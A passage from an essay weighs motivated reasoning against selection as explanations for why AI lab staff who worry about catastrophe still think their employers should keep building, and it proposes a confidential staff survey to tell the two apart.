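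This explanation is easy to overuse, though, since a critic can dismiss any argument by saying that the speaker wanted it to be true. It also applies to the other side. LeCun, Andreessen and David Sacks all had money in AI when they played down the danger or attacked the people warning about it.

Selection is consistent with the disagreements among people who have worked at the labs. Coxon and the Anthropic colleagues who publicly supported parts of his post largely agreed about the danger, but he resigned and they stayed. People who think nobody should build superintelligence, such as Yudkowsky, don't run frontier labs. Anyone who thought a careful lab should stay out of the race would not have become a founder, so the founders' agreement that one should enter is very weak evidence that they are right. Selection explains less about the industry as a whole. Mistral and Cohere raised money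 without warning of extinction, so labs never needed a safety narrative to survive.

Motivated reasoning and selection are hard to tell apart from outside a lab, since both would produce a staff of worried people who think their own employer should keep going. A lab could distinguish them by asking its staff in confidence every year how likely a catastrophe is and whether the company makes one less likely. If motivated reasoning is the cause, individual employees should become more confident that the company reduces the risk as their shares become more valuable. If selection is the cause, individual answers should stay about the same, and the average should change only as people join and leave.
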